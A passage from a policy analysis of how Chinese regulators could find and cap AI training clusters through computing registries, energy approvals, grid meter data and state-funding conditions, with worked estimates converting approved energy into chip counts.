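3. The supplier's entry goes on file with the national node and into the regional library of identifiers.
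4. The supplier connects its computing to the node through a standard interface.
5. The node collects information on the supplier's computing, the jobs it receives and the applications that run on it, and reports it to the national node.

The monitoring in the last step is meant to run in real time, through a gateway that recognizes the identifiers. At regional nodes, companies build the systems that serve the market, but the local communications administration, a government regulator, builds the systems that assign identifiers and monitor operations. A company therefore wouldn't control the official record of its own capacity, although it would still supply much of the information.

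An identifier with a location and an owner would largely meet the location test. It is unconfirmed whether the code identifies a building or only a city. The code may also apply to a pool of computing capacity, which a supplier could spread over several buildings or move between them without customers seeing a difference.

### What Xiamen asks for, chip by chip

The most detailed rules come from a city. Xiamen's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) tells the operators of computing centers how to send data to the city's scheduling platform. They report every day, and the file includes:

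| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Chips | One entry per AI chip or card: its number, server, brand, model and rated computing power |
| Servers | Number, name, processors and memory |
| Customers | Name, social credit code and industry |
| Computing rented | Petaflops per customer per day, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Use | 24 hourly figures per customer, for AI chips, memory, storage and network |
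| Sales | Computing sold and still available; number of customers |

Xiamen's system fills the gaps on chips and tenants in the energy records. For example, an official could see that an AI developer was renting 10,000 petaflops and had kept its chips 90% busy, day and night, for a month. Operators also have to submit contract information, including a code for what the customer uses the computing for. It is unconfirmed whether those codes include one for model training.

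The report's overall GPU usage rate can mislead anyone using the report as a registry, because Xiamen defines it as the share of capacity that the center has rented out. A center with half its capacity rented reports 50% even if its customers leave the chips idle. The hourly figures for each customer measure how hard the chips are working.

The daily report also doesn't show which chips a customer is using. It links each chip to a server and each server to a pool, but gives every customer's total separately. If two customers rent from a center with several pools, an official can't tell whether one of them has a single large cluster or pieces of several.

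Operators encrypt and sign each file, so the platform can confirm who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature doesn't prove that the contents are true, because an operator could leave out a few hundred chips and still sign the file. Comparing the file with meter readings could expose a large omission, since the unreported chips would still use electricity.

The biggest limit is which centers report. The document allows only one pool type, "public", and its format assumes that the center rents out computing. The rules also cover only Xiamen, and it is unconfirmed how many centers follow them or whether other cities ask for as much information.

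### Private companies' own clusters

MIIT's plan is likewise about public computing. The term seems to mean computing that others can use, whoever owns it, since one of the plan's goals is to connect leading companies' public computing. MIIT's explanation of the plan describes resources that users can find and use. A company that trains models on its own chips and rents nothing out has no obvious reason to register those chips.

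Joining Shanghai's computing platforms is voluntary. In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited companies to apply as suppliers, users or technical partners. Suppliers promise to report the type and amount of their computing, normally for at least a year, and in return the city recommends them to customers and may give them financial support. Each applicant can choose only one role, and only suppliers have to report what they own. An AI developer that has its own cluster but wants to rent more computing could apply as a user and would not have to report its cluster.

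The National Data Administration's platform probably includes some private clusters. It covers all ten data center clusters in the hubs, where private companies have built a great deal. In Inner Mongolia, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence by the middle of 2026 and had together invested more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily. It would be hard to monitor 72% of the country's AI computing without including any of those sites. But no source confirms that a particular company's training cluster is on the platform. Even if one is, its entry could be just a total that the owner declared once, without the hourly detail that Xiamen collects.

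The small schedulable share is consistent with this. A company that needs its chips for its own models has little reason to let a government platform assign them to other customers. If such companies appear on the platform at all, their chips are probably in the large share that it monitors but can't schedule.

### Joining the records

To get from a meter reading to a list of chips, an official has to know that two records describe the same site. Shanghai shows how scattered the records of one city can be:

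| Shanghai system | Agency | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Online monitoring of key energy users | Market regulator | Metered energy |
| Data center energy monitoring | Economy and information technology commission | Metered energy |
| Energy and carbon platform for industry and communications | Economy and information technology commission | Yearly efficiency reports from sites with more than 800 standard racks |
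| Computing monitoring and scheduling | Data bureau, with the communications administration | Type and amount of computing |
| Yangtze delta computing interconnection | Communications administration, with the data bureau | Type and amount of computing |

Two codes could link such systems. The first is the project code that every investment receives when a company registers it. The second is the unified social credit code, which has 18 characters and identifies a single company or other organization. Inner Mongolia's energy declaration form has fields for both.

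If an AI developer rents computing from a data center, an official could start with the developer's credit code in a report like Xiamen's, which also shows how much computing the developer rents and from which center. The official could then use the center's own credit code to find its energy approval, which gives its address and expected yearly energy use. If the grid company stores credit codes, the official could use the same code to find the center's electricity account. With the meter readings, the official could check whether the center uses enough electricity to run the chips it has reported.

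Each step in linking these records has a weakness. In Xiamen's daily report, the center identifies itself by a number the platform assigned, so linking it to a credit code requires a table that matches the two. The report doesn't include an address, electricity use or a project code. If the center's company owns five buildings, its credit code leads to five energy approvals, and only a project code or an address can show which building holds the chips.

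Large groups also list their data centers under many different companies. In the 2026 inspection lists from Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委), Tencent's AI computing center appears under Shanghai Longrui Information Technology, and Alibaba's buildings in Fengjing appear under Chengyun Xiangyu. An official who searched only for Tencent's own credit code would miss its computing center.

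Some evidence suggests that agencies already combine their records. The National Energy Administration's first annual report on AI and energy gives three-year growth rates for computing's electricity use in individual hubs, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸算力網絡 平均增速39%*. Someone must have sorted customers' electricity data by hub and type of business to calculate these rates. The agency's count of large clusters also matches the National Data Administration's. Shanghai's June invitation covered two platforms, so a supplier's single application gives its details to both the data bureau and the communications administration.

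Officials in Inner Mongolia must enter violations of the energy review rules, by builders and the firms that advise them, in both the investment approval platform and the region's social credit platform. They also publish the violations on a government credit website. This sharing covers only companies that break the rules, which is a small part of what a registry would need.

No published rule or report confirms that an agency matches chip records with energy approvals or meter readings. Inner Mongolia would be a natural place to start matching them, because officials there already record approved energy use and later consumption in one database, and the region has its own platform for monitoring computing.

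## What approved power reveals about an AI cluster

An official who has only a data center's energy approval can estimate how many AI chips the site could run. The approval gives yearly energy use in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), which the official must convert to electricity and then to a number of chips.

### From coal to chips

The national standard for energy conversions is *General Rules for Calculation of the Comprehensive Energy Consumption* (2020). The 2008 edition defined a kilogram of coal equivalent as fuel that gives off 29,307 kilojoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so by heat content it equals about 0.1228 kg of coal equivalent, though officials commonly use 0.1229.

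For an approval of 10,000 tce a year, the steps are:

1. Divide 10 million kg by 0.1229 to get the yearly electricity, 81.4 million kWh.
2. Divide that by the 8,760 hours in a year to get the average load, 9.3 MW.
3. Divide the load by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) to get the computing equipment's share. At 1.2, the limit for new projects in the hubs, this is 7.7 MW.
4. Divide the equipment's load by the power per chip. At 1.3 kW for each H100, the site could run about 6,000.

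The 1.3 kW includes 700 watts for the chip. The rest is the chip's share of the power used by the server's processors, memory and fans, and by the network. The calculation assumes that every chip runs at full power all year.

Many Chinese clusters use Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the whole system draws about 559 kW and delivers 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision. That is roughly 1.46 kW and 0.78 petaflops per chip, compared with 0.99 petaflops for an H100. Huawei has since announced larger systems with newer chips, but their power draw in use is unconfirmed.

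| Approved energy per year | Average load | H100s | Or Ascend 910Cs | Computing of the Ascends, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tce | 0.93 MW | 600 | 530 | 420 |
| 5,000 tce | 4.6 MW | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 tce | 9.3 MW | 6,000 | 5,300 | 4,200 |
| 50,000 tce | 46 MW | 30,000 | 27,000 | 21,000 |

Officials measure the 500,000 tce threshold for national review differently, counting the coal burned to generate the electricity, roughly 0.3 kg per kWh. At that rate, 500,000 tce is about 1.67 billion kWh a year, or an average load of 190 MW. A site with that load could run about 122,000 H100s or 109,000 Ascend 910Cs.

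The American company xAI used around 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The same cluster in China would draw about 156 MW, and a province could approve it without the NDRC even if the national tier covers data centers.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, the size that Chinese statistics single out, is much easier to place. At full power it would use about 16,800 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year with H100s, or about 18,800 with Ascend 910Cs. The owner of the H100 cluster would have to forecast an average load under 60% of full power to stay below Inner Mongolia's 10,000 tce line for regional approval.

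Clusters of this size use only a small share of the electricity that goes to computing in China. If each of the 42 large clusters that officials counted at the end of 2025 had exactly 10,000 H100s, together they would use 5.7 billion kWh a year, or 3.4% of what China's computing centers used in 2025. Many of the 42 are probably larger, but a new training cluster would still barely change the national figures.

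### The range of error

The estimate of 6,000 H100s depends on several assumptions that an official may be unable to check from the approval. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the approval at 10,000 tce.

| Assumption | Computing, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H100s at full power, PUE of 1.2 | 6,000 |
| PUE of 1.34 | 5,300 |
| PUE of 1.5 | 4,800 |
| Chips average 70% of full power | 8,500 |
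| Site uses 10% more energy than approved | 6,500 |
| 1 kW per H100 for the whole site | 9,300 |
| Ascend 910Cs instead of H100s | 4,200 |
| Nvidia H20s instead of H100s | 1,200 |

The estimate at 1 kW per chip follows *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which treats a 10 MW facility as equal to about 10,000 H100s. The paper uses 10 MW as the size above which satellites can reliably find a data center, and a round number is good enough for that. But 1 kW per chip would overstate a cap on the cluster's size by more than half, because it leaves little power for cooling and the rest of the server.

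The figure for chips at 70% of full power shows a weakness in the approval. An approval is for a year's total energy use, so a company whose chips are often idle can install more of them without exceeding it. The company could then run all its chips at once whenever it wanted.

The errors can also add up. A site with Ascend chips and a PUE of 1.34 would have the computing of about 3,700 H100s. A site that uses 10% more energy than approved, and whose H100s average 70% of full power, could have about 9,400. A range this wide matters little for finding clusters, since an inspector would want to visit the site either way. But it would make a cap of 5,000 H100-equivalents impossible to enforce from the approval alone.

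### From a training run back to a permit

The calculation also works in reverse. Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The number of chips a run needs is:

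Chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into training, after delays such as waiting for data from other chips. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore needs about 2,900 H100s, and one of 10²⁶ needs about 29,000. The chips draw most of their full power even at 40% utilization, so the electricity estimate stays at 1.3 kW each.

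The best-documented Chinese training run produced DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had used 512 H800s to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. It is unconfirmed whether any Chinese developer has published the chip count and running time of a model it trained in 2026.

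The next table gives each cluster's energy use if it ran all year, and the office that would review it under Inner Mongolia's current rules.

| Cluster | Chips | Average load | Energy per year | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, training on top of V3 | 512 H800s | 0.8 MW | 860 tce | Nobody; the company files a declaration |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 3.2 MW | 3,400 tce | County |
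| 10²⁵ operations in 100 days | 2,900 H100s | 4.6 MW | 4,900 tce | County |
| 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 29,000 H100s | 46 MW | 49,000 tce | Region |

A county office could therefore approve a cluster able to train a model at the EU's threshold. The cluster's energy use is so close to the 5,000 tce line that with a PUE of 1.25 instead of 1.2, the approval would fall to the city. Under the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's proposed rules, a district would handle the same cluster. Under Zhejiang's draft rules, a city could have approved even the cluster for 10²⁶ operations.

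DeepSeek's 2,048 chips may have shared a building with other equipment, in which case the real files would show a larger approval covering the whole site. The site's location and who reviewed it are unconfirmed.

A run also uses much less electricity than its cluster does in a year. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At 1.56 kW per chip with cooling, that is about 4.35 million kWh, or 535 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). A site built for that one run and switched off afterwards would have used less energy that year than the 1,000 tce threshold for a review.

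The approved energy sets an upper limit on how much training a site can do. A run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s at 40% utilization takes about 1,350 tce of electricity, however many chips share the work. A site that stays within 1,000 tce a year could not complete that run in a year, while one with 10,000 tce could complete about seven. The larger site would need about 16 months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

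### Which chips

The approved power figure does not identify the chips, which vary widely in computing speed per watt. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export rules. Its rated power is 400 watts, more than half that of an H100, but Tom's Hardware lists its 16-bit speed as 148 teraflops (0.148 petaflops), about 15% of the H100's. With the same 600-watt allowance for its share of the server and network, each H20 needs about 1 kW.

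Tom's Hardware also writes that DeepSeek trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia chips (30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s). DeepSeek's own figure of 512 chips suggests that 50,000 is at most the total the company had access to. If all 50,000 were in one place, the site would use about 72,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. The H20s would take more than half of the power for computing equipment but supply less than a fifth of the computing. An official who estimated the site's computing from its power use, assuming it ran only H100s, would get about 43,000 H100-equivalents instead of the correct figure of about 24,500.

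Operators' figures for computing can be just as unclear. According to Chinese government statements reported by Tom's Hardware, a data center in Xinjiang has 24,000 petaflops, which is said to equal about 12,000 H100s. That is two petaflops per chip, twice the H100's 16-bit speed, so the figure probably uses a lower precision. The site's power use would help confirm the number of chips. It would draw about 19 MW with 12,000 H100s and 37 MW with the 24,000 that a 16-bit figure would imply, a gap too large for errors in the PUE to explain.

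### Whose chips

Like MIIT's inspection forms, the energy report that Inner Mongolia's measures require has no item for tenants, and a tenant could move in years after the review. An AI developer could therefore train a large model as a tenant without appearing in any energy file.

Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Chinese institutions increasingly rent time on servers with banned Nvidia chips. In December 2025, for example, the School of Cyberspace Security at Beihang University, which is under US sanctions, sought to rent computing at the level of the H200, the H100's successor. Renting would not require a new building or grid connection at the university, so the work would not show up in its electricity use.

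Even a named customer may not be the one training the model. Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology, a company in Hubei, stated in a regulatory filing that it would install 128 H200 servers for the telecommunications company China Unicom. Reuters put the cost at 307 million yuan. China Unicom sells computing to other businesses, so an official would still need its customer records to find out who is using the servers.

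Energy files would still supplement other ways of tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, though its search covered only large sites. It could trace a further 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. For those chips, an energy file could identify the building and its owner, but identifying the user would require sales or rental records.

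### Training or serving users

A site's load curve, which shows its power use over time, can help show whether its chips are training models or answering users' questions. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, often within seconds. Meta reported in its 2024 Llama 3 paper that these swings could reach tens of megawatts across a data center. Chips that answer users' questions work more independently, and their total load tends to be higher when people are awake.

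A grid meter that stores a reading every 15 minutes would miss fast swings in a training cluster's power draw. If the cluster drew 10 MW for eight seconds, then 5 MW for two seconds while the chips exchanged results, and repeated this all day, the meter would record a steady 9 MW. A steady load day and night could come from training, or from a company filling quiet hours with other work, such as processing documents in bulk. Training a reasoning model can also look like serving users, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which the developer uses to adjust the model according to how good they are.

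Faster meters inside the building would give officials more detailed data. Even then, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it "likely difficult" to classify what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use. They think it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Inspectors could then record the power use of known training and serving jobs and compare later readings with those examples.

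Scher and Thiergart are cautious partly because they have in mind a well-resourced state trying to break an international agreement. Such an operator could run useless calculations during the pauses, or use batteries to smooth the load. Some operators do similar things for innocent reasons, since large swings can strain the grid. A Chinese ministry checking a private company would usually face a less capable opponent, but Scher and Thiergart leave that kind of domestic regulation to future research. It is unconfirmed how accurately anyone could classify Chinese data centers from their existing meter readings.

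Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the network. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would not need access to the company's code, but they would have to enter the building and monitor the equipment.

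They also describe a system of accounts in which the operator records every job and shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. Electricity readings could help check the total. A site with 6,000 H100s has about 52 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 86% of those chip-hours before officials could rule out one such run. Someone would also have to verify the entries, because a company could label a training job as customer service.

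### Bloomberg's search of the files

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on Chinese investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to reveal plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips at some three dozen data centers in western China. The chips were H100s and H200s, which US rules barred companies from selling to China without a license.

About 70% of the planned computing, some 80,500 chips, was to go into a single compound in Yiwu County, in eastern Xinjiang. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services.

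At full load, the planned chips in Yiwu would draw about 126 MW and use 135,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year. If the compound was one project, it would have needed an energy review by the regional government. Bloomberg contacted eight data center operators in Yiwu, so the compound may have had several owners who filed separately. Even if the eight had split the chips equally, each would have used about 17,000 tce a year, still enough for regional review. The other 38 projects shared the remaining 34,500 chips, an average of about 900 chips and 1,500 tce a year each, so most of them were probably decided locally.

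Yet another office could hold the records of later changes at such sites. Under draft rules published by the Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology, development and reform offices would review new buildings and expansions, while industry offices would review technical upgrades. If officials treated new servers in an existing hall as an upgrade, one department would hold the energy file for the building and another would hold the file for its newest chips.

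Bloomberg's reporters learned the chip models from documents in which companies described their projects. In one of the larger plans, Nyocor, a Tianjin energy company, intended to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250. The Decoder reported that Nyocor meant to lease the first 250 servers to Infinigence AI. Infinigence supplies computing to AI developers, so the eventual users remained unknown.

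Reuters found similar details in December 2025, when it reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers. The table adds estimated yearly energy use for the projects in the two investigations, assuming eight chips per server and full load all year at a PUE of 1.2.

| Project | Planned equipment | Customer reported | Estimated energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu compound, Xinjiang | 80,500 H100s and H200s | None | 135,000 tce |
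| Urumqi Jiangsuan, Xinjiang | 8,000 H200s, 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, 4,500 Ascend 910C servers | None | 90,000 tce |
| Burqin County, Xinjiang | 1,000 servers with Chinese chips, 100 with H100s or H200s | None | 16,000 tce |
| Nyocor, all phases | 5,000 H100s | Infinigence AI, for the first 2,000 | 8,400 tce |
| Xiaogan Yunqi, Hubei | 128 H200 servers | China Unicom | 1,700 tce |
| Binhai County, Jiangsu | 48 H200 servers | None | 650 tce |

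The Urumqi plan shows why an official would want both kinds of record. Its stated capacity is 20,000 petaflops, but the H200s would supply about 8,000 and 4,500 Ascend servers with eight chips each would add 28,000. The figures match only if each Ascend server holds about three chips or the plan measures computing differently. With three chips per server, the site would use about 48,000 tce a year instead of 90,000, so the energy approval could show which explanation was closer.

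Approved energy would be much less useful in Burqin. If the Chinese chips drew as much power as the Ascend 910C, the Nvidia servers would account for less than a tenth of the site's load, and an official could not tell from the approved energy whether the company had installed them.

### Planned chips and real ones

The documents did not explain how the companies would get chips they could not legally buy. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 of them or could do so. Tom's Hardware reported that two senior Biden administration officials estimated there were about 25,000 restricted chips in the country, less than a quarter of what the projects called for. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no smuggling network able to send more than 100,000 chips to one location.

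Those same people, who were close to the US investigations, had not known about the construction in Xinjiang. Journalists found this group of planned clusters by working from project records, which is strong evidence for the location test. Officials in Beijing could presumably have found the clusters faster, since they would not have had to assemble the records from outside.

The investigation gives much less support for a cap based on such files. Companies had described the equipment they hoped to install, and some may have overstated it to win approval, land or investors. Construction in Yiwu continued, but a finished hall may contain no chips. The compound's electricity use would be better evidence. A steady load of 126 MW would be consistent with the full number of chips, while 10 MW would mean that most were missing or switched off. No such reading is public, and the number of chips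 now in the compound is unconfirmed.

Purchase records can help show what equipment was bought for a planned data center, but sellers and buyers do not always make them easy to read. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a US research organization that studies illicit networks, covers Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In those contracts, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for about 11.9 million yuan. Restricted Nvidia chips were often part of large orders with many products and vendors, which made individual purchases harder to spot.

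Publicity may also change what companies write. After Bloomberg's report, a company planning to use smuggled chips had good reason to leave the chip model out of any document that outsiders might see. It would have more trouble keeping the energy figure vague, because it needs enough approved electricity to run whatever it installs.

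## How Beijing could cap or close a site

A company that leaves its chip models out of its paperwork still needs officials to approve its energy use, a grid company to connect it and a local government to let it keep running. Each requirement gives the authorities some way to cap a training cluster's size or shut it down. The table lists these controls in the order a site would encounter them, using Inner Mongolia's measures where the details depend on provincial rules.

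| Lever | Legal basis | Who decides | How fast | Confirmed use on a data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse approval | Order No. 31 and provincial rules | The office reviewing the project | Two and a half to six weeks | None |
| Approve a smaller load | City energy quotas | City government | Before the energy review | Shanghai, 2021 |
| Suspend a locality's applications | Order No. 31 and provincial rules | NDRC or the province | At once, for new projects only | None |
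| Limit grid capacity | Supply contract; load management rules | Grid company and local government | Hours, once ordered | None for AI sites |
| Charge more for electricity | City pricing rules | City energy officials | The following year | Beijing's rule applies from 2026; no charged site is known |
| Order correction | Inner Mongolia, article 27 | Local energy office | No fixed deadline | None |
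| Revoke the approval | Inner Mongolia, article 26 | The office that gave it | No fixed deadline | None |
| Order closure | Inner Mongolia, article 25 | Local government | After a missed deadline | None |

### Refusing and suspending approvals

A refusal stops a cluster before anyone has spent much money on it. But reviewers have no criterion that concerns the amount of computing, apart from the half-full rule, which discourages large new sites in cities where most racks are empty. Under Inner Mongolia's measures, reviewers who wanted to refuse a 100 MW cluster for being too big would have to argue that it endangered the region's energy or carbon targets. The NDRC wrote the national order, so it could add a limit on computing to the review.

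The NDRC can also stop accepting applications from provinces that are far behind on their energy and carbon targets, and it decides for how long, according to Lexis China. Provinces review most projects themselves, so this would apparently hold up only those in the 500,000-tonne national tier. Inner Mongolia has a similar power over its cities, which covers smaller projects because the region reviews everything from 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) up. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission proposed the same power over the capital's districts in its December 2025 draft.

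Suspension is a blunt way to limit AI because it would stop a new steelworks as well as a new data center in the same city, and it would leave every existing cluster running.

### Shanghai's energy quotas

Shanghai, which has rationed energy among new projects, is the clearest case of officials fixing the size of data centers. In the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2021年拟新建数据中心项目的通知* (2021), the city invited companies to compete for room for about 30,000 racks. Each project needed 18 to 30 MW of rack power. Applicants had to show written support from their district government and evidence of customer demand, such as contracts.

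The city chose ten projects that July, and the commission's list of winners gives each 3,000 racks and 18 MW, the minimum. It is unconfirmed whether any of them had asked for more. The winners had four months to apply for their energy review and prepare for construction, six months to start building and two years to open. The city could take back the quota if they missed those deadlines, but whether it ever did is unconfirmed.

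At 1.3 kW per chip, 18 MW of racks can power about 13,800 H100s, so the quota would not have kept any site below 10,000 chips. It also applied to projects, not to owners or campuses. For example, Lingang Computing won 18 MW in 2021 for the first phase of its public cloud center in the east of the city. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) lists another 18 MW for "stage 1.2" of the same phase. Together, the two allocations could power nearly 28,000 H100s.

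A cap written in racks would also need to state the kilowatts per rack, because definitions of a "standard" rack differ. Shanghai's quotas use 6 kW, while the national convention is 2.5 kW. An 18 MW site therefore has 3,000 standard racks by Shanghai's definition and 7,200 by the national one. If Shanghai's inspection lists also use 6 kW racks, their threshold of 800 racks is 4.8 MW instead of 2 MW.

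Shanghai had loosened the system by its next call for projects. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) kept the 18 MW minimum but set no maximum, so a larger site was acceptable if it earned enough. Each project had to bring in at least 200,000 yuan of revenue, including from business that the site supports, and 10,000 yuan of tax a year for each kilowatt. For an 18 MW site, that is 3.6 billion yuan of revenue and 180 million yuan of tax. Districts also had to fit each project's energy use within their own targets, with a firm limit on energy intensity (energy used per unit of economic output) and a flexible one on total energy use.

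### Limiting the grid connection

A grid company can cap a site's power draw by refusing to install more transformers. This limit applies at every moment, unlike an approval for a year's total energy use.

The limit is looser at sites with spare transformers for emergencies, and it doesn't cover power from a dedicated wind or solar line. Officials would need grounds to order a cut at an existing site. The NDRC's 2023 rules on load management let local governments restrict customers' power during shortages, but a cap on AI would have to apply when power was plentiful too. Officials did use power cuts to close cryptocurrency mines in 2021.

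Large electricity customers already pay for their peak demand as well as the energy they use. In State Grid's price list for Shaanxi for February 2026, a big industrial user supplied at 110 kilovolts pays 32 yuan a month for each kilowatt of its highest demand, plus about 0.61 yuan per kWh. A data center that peaks at 15 MW would pay a demand charge of 5.8 million yuan a year. Because the charge rises with the size of the site, officials already have a way to price megawatts, although the charge is meant to pay for the grid.

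### Charging inefficient sites more

Beijing instead charges for inefficiency. Under the city's plan for existing data centers, sites with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1.35 pay a surcharge from 2026, based on the previous year's figures. It applies only to part of their electricity:

Electricity surcharged = total electricity × (actual PUE − 1.35) ÷ actual PUE

The surcharge is 0.2 yuan per kWh for sites with a PUE of up to 1.7 and 0.5 yuan per kWh for sites above that. The table applies the formula to sites whose computing equipment draws a steady 10 MW.

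| PUE | Electricity per year | Part surcharged | Yearly surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 118 million kWh | None | None |
| 1.5 | 131 million kWh | 13 million kWh | 2.6 million yuan |
| 1.7 | 149 million kWh | 31 million kWh | 6.1 million yuan |
| 1.8 | 158 million kWh | 39 million kWh | 19.7 million yuan |

The site with a PUE of 1.5 has an electricity bill of about 100 million yuan at 0.76 yuan per kWh, which a China Mobile manager gave as the low end of costs around Beijing. The surcharge adds less than 3%. Improving the cooling to reach a PUE of 1.35 would save the owner about 10 million yuan in electricity, roughly four times the surcharge. A company that has made the improvement can apply to have the surcharge lifted after three months of stable operation.

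National policy may soon weaken the penalty. In June 2026, the NDRC and other departments told regions they could merge their punitive electricity prices into one, with a surcharge of at most 0.1 yuan per kWh, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission and other departments* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether this covers data centers. If it does, and Beijing keeps its formula, the surcharge on the least efficient site in the table would fall from 19.7 million to 3.9 million yuan.

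Even a steep electricity surcharge would do little to stop an AI developer. Dagong Credit relays an estimate that electricity makes up 60 to 70% of a data center's operating costs, but that share evidently leaves out the cost of buying AI chips. The 128 H200 servers that a Hubei company planned to install for China Unicom cost about 300,000 yuan per chip. Each chip uses some 13,700 kWh a year with cooling, so a surcharge of 0.5 yuan per kWh would add 6,800 yuan a year, or about 2% of the chip's price. The surcharge would affect a landlord who owns only the building and the cooling much more.

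### Correction, revocation and closure

If a running site exceeds its approved energy use by 10%, officials can order a correction. Under Inner Mongolia's measures, the same margin applies to the site's carbon emissions and its energy use per unit of product. If the company can't or won't comply, the local energy office punishes it under other laws. The measures don't set the deadline for correction or the penalty.

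The 10% margin is 2 MW for a site approved at 20 MW and 25 MW for one approved at 250 MW, enough for about 1,300 and 16,000 more H100s respectively. The owner of a very large campus could therefore add a 10,000-chip cluster without reaching the threshold at which officials can order a correction.

The office that approved a project can revoke its approval only for dishonesty. It must do so if the company split the project to avoid a higher level of review or submitted false documents. A company that forecast 9,000 tce and used 15,000 might have lied, or its chips might have been busier than it expected. Officials couldn't tell which from the meter readings alone.

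A site without a valid approval can lose its right to operate. The local energy office first orders it to stop construction or operation and sets a deadline to fix the problem. If the owner meets the conditions, the site may continue with a certificate in place of the missing approval. If not, the office asks the government at its own level to order closure. The measures allow closure for "production projects" (*shengchanxing xiangmu*) but don't specify whether a data center is one.

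These powers therefore work much better against an unapproved or fraudulent site than against an honest one that the central government has decided is too large. To close a properly approved cluster that stays within its energy limit, officials would need a new rule or a direct order from above.

### What Beijing's random checks found

In the last quarter of 2025, inspectors from the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission checked whether 32 projects had complied with their energy reviews. Judging by their names, at least 12 were data or computing centers. They included an AI computing center in Shijingshan, a computing center in Miyun and another belonging to a subsidiary of the display maker BOE.

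The inspectors found no violation at any of the 12. The only project they faulted was a Sinovac vaccine research center, and the company was still correcting the problem when the commission published the results.

Officials did all the checks online, ten of them on a single day, so the clean results mainly concern paperwork. The sample is also small. If a fifth of the city's data centers were breaking the rules and the checks caught every offender, all 12 in a random sample would still pass about 7% of the time. The checks do show that officials can examine data centers quickly once they have the files.

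The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) lists 17 sites as priorities for efficiency inspections. They include buildings at Tencent's center in Songjiang, Alibaba's in Fengjing and China Telecom's in Lingang. Earlier phases of these three centers won quotas in 2021 or were related to those that did. An official could compare each quota with the equipment the company now reports. Whether any of the 17 failed its inspection is unconfirmed.

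### The instruction on foreign chips

In late 2025, the central authorities apparently regulated individual projects in much more detail than the energy rules do. Two people told Reuters that officials had ordered new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

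The instruction stopped some projects before construction began. One was a site in a northwestern province where a private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips. This case shows that a condition about chips can halt a privately developed cluster within weeks, even without an energy violation. Applying the instruction required information about each project's funding, progress and planned chip supplier, little of which is in the energy review files.

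Beijing could cap computing by attaching a maximum number of chips to state funding. This condition would have a wide reach, because AI data center projects have drawn over $100 billion in state funding since 2021 and most Chinese data centers have received some. It would not cover a developer that paid for its own cluster.

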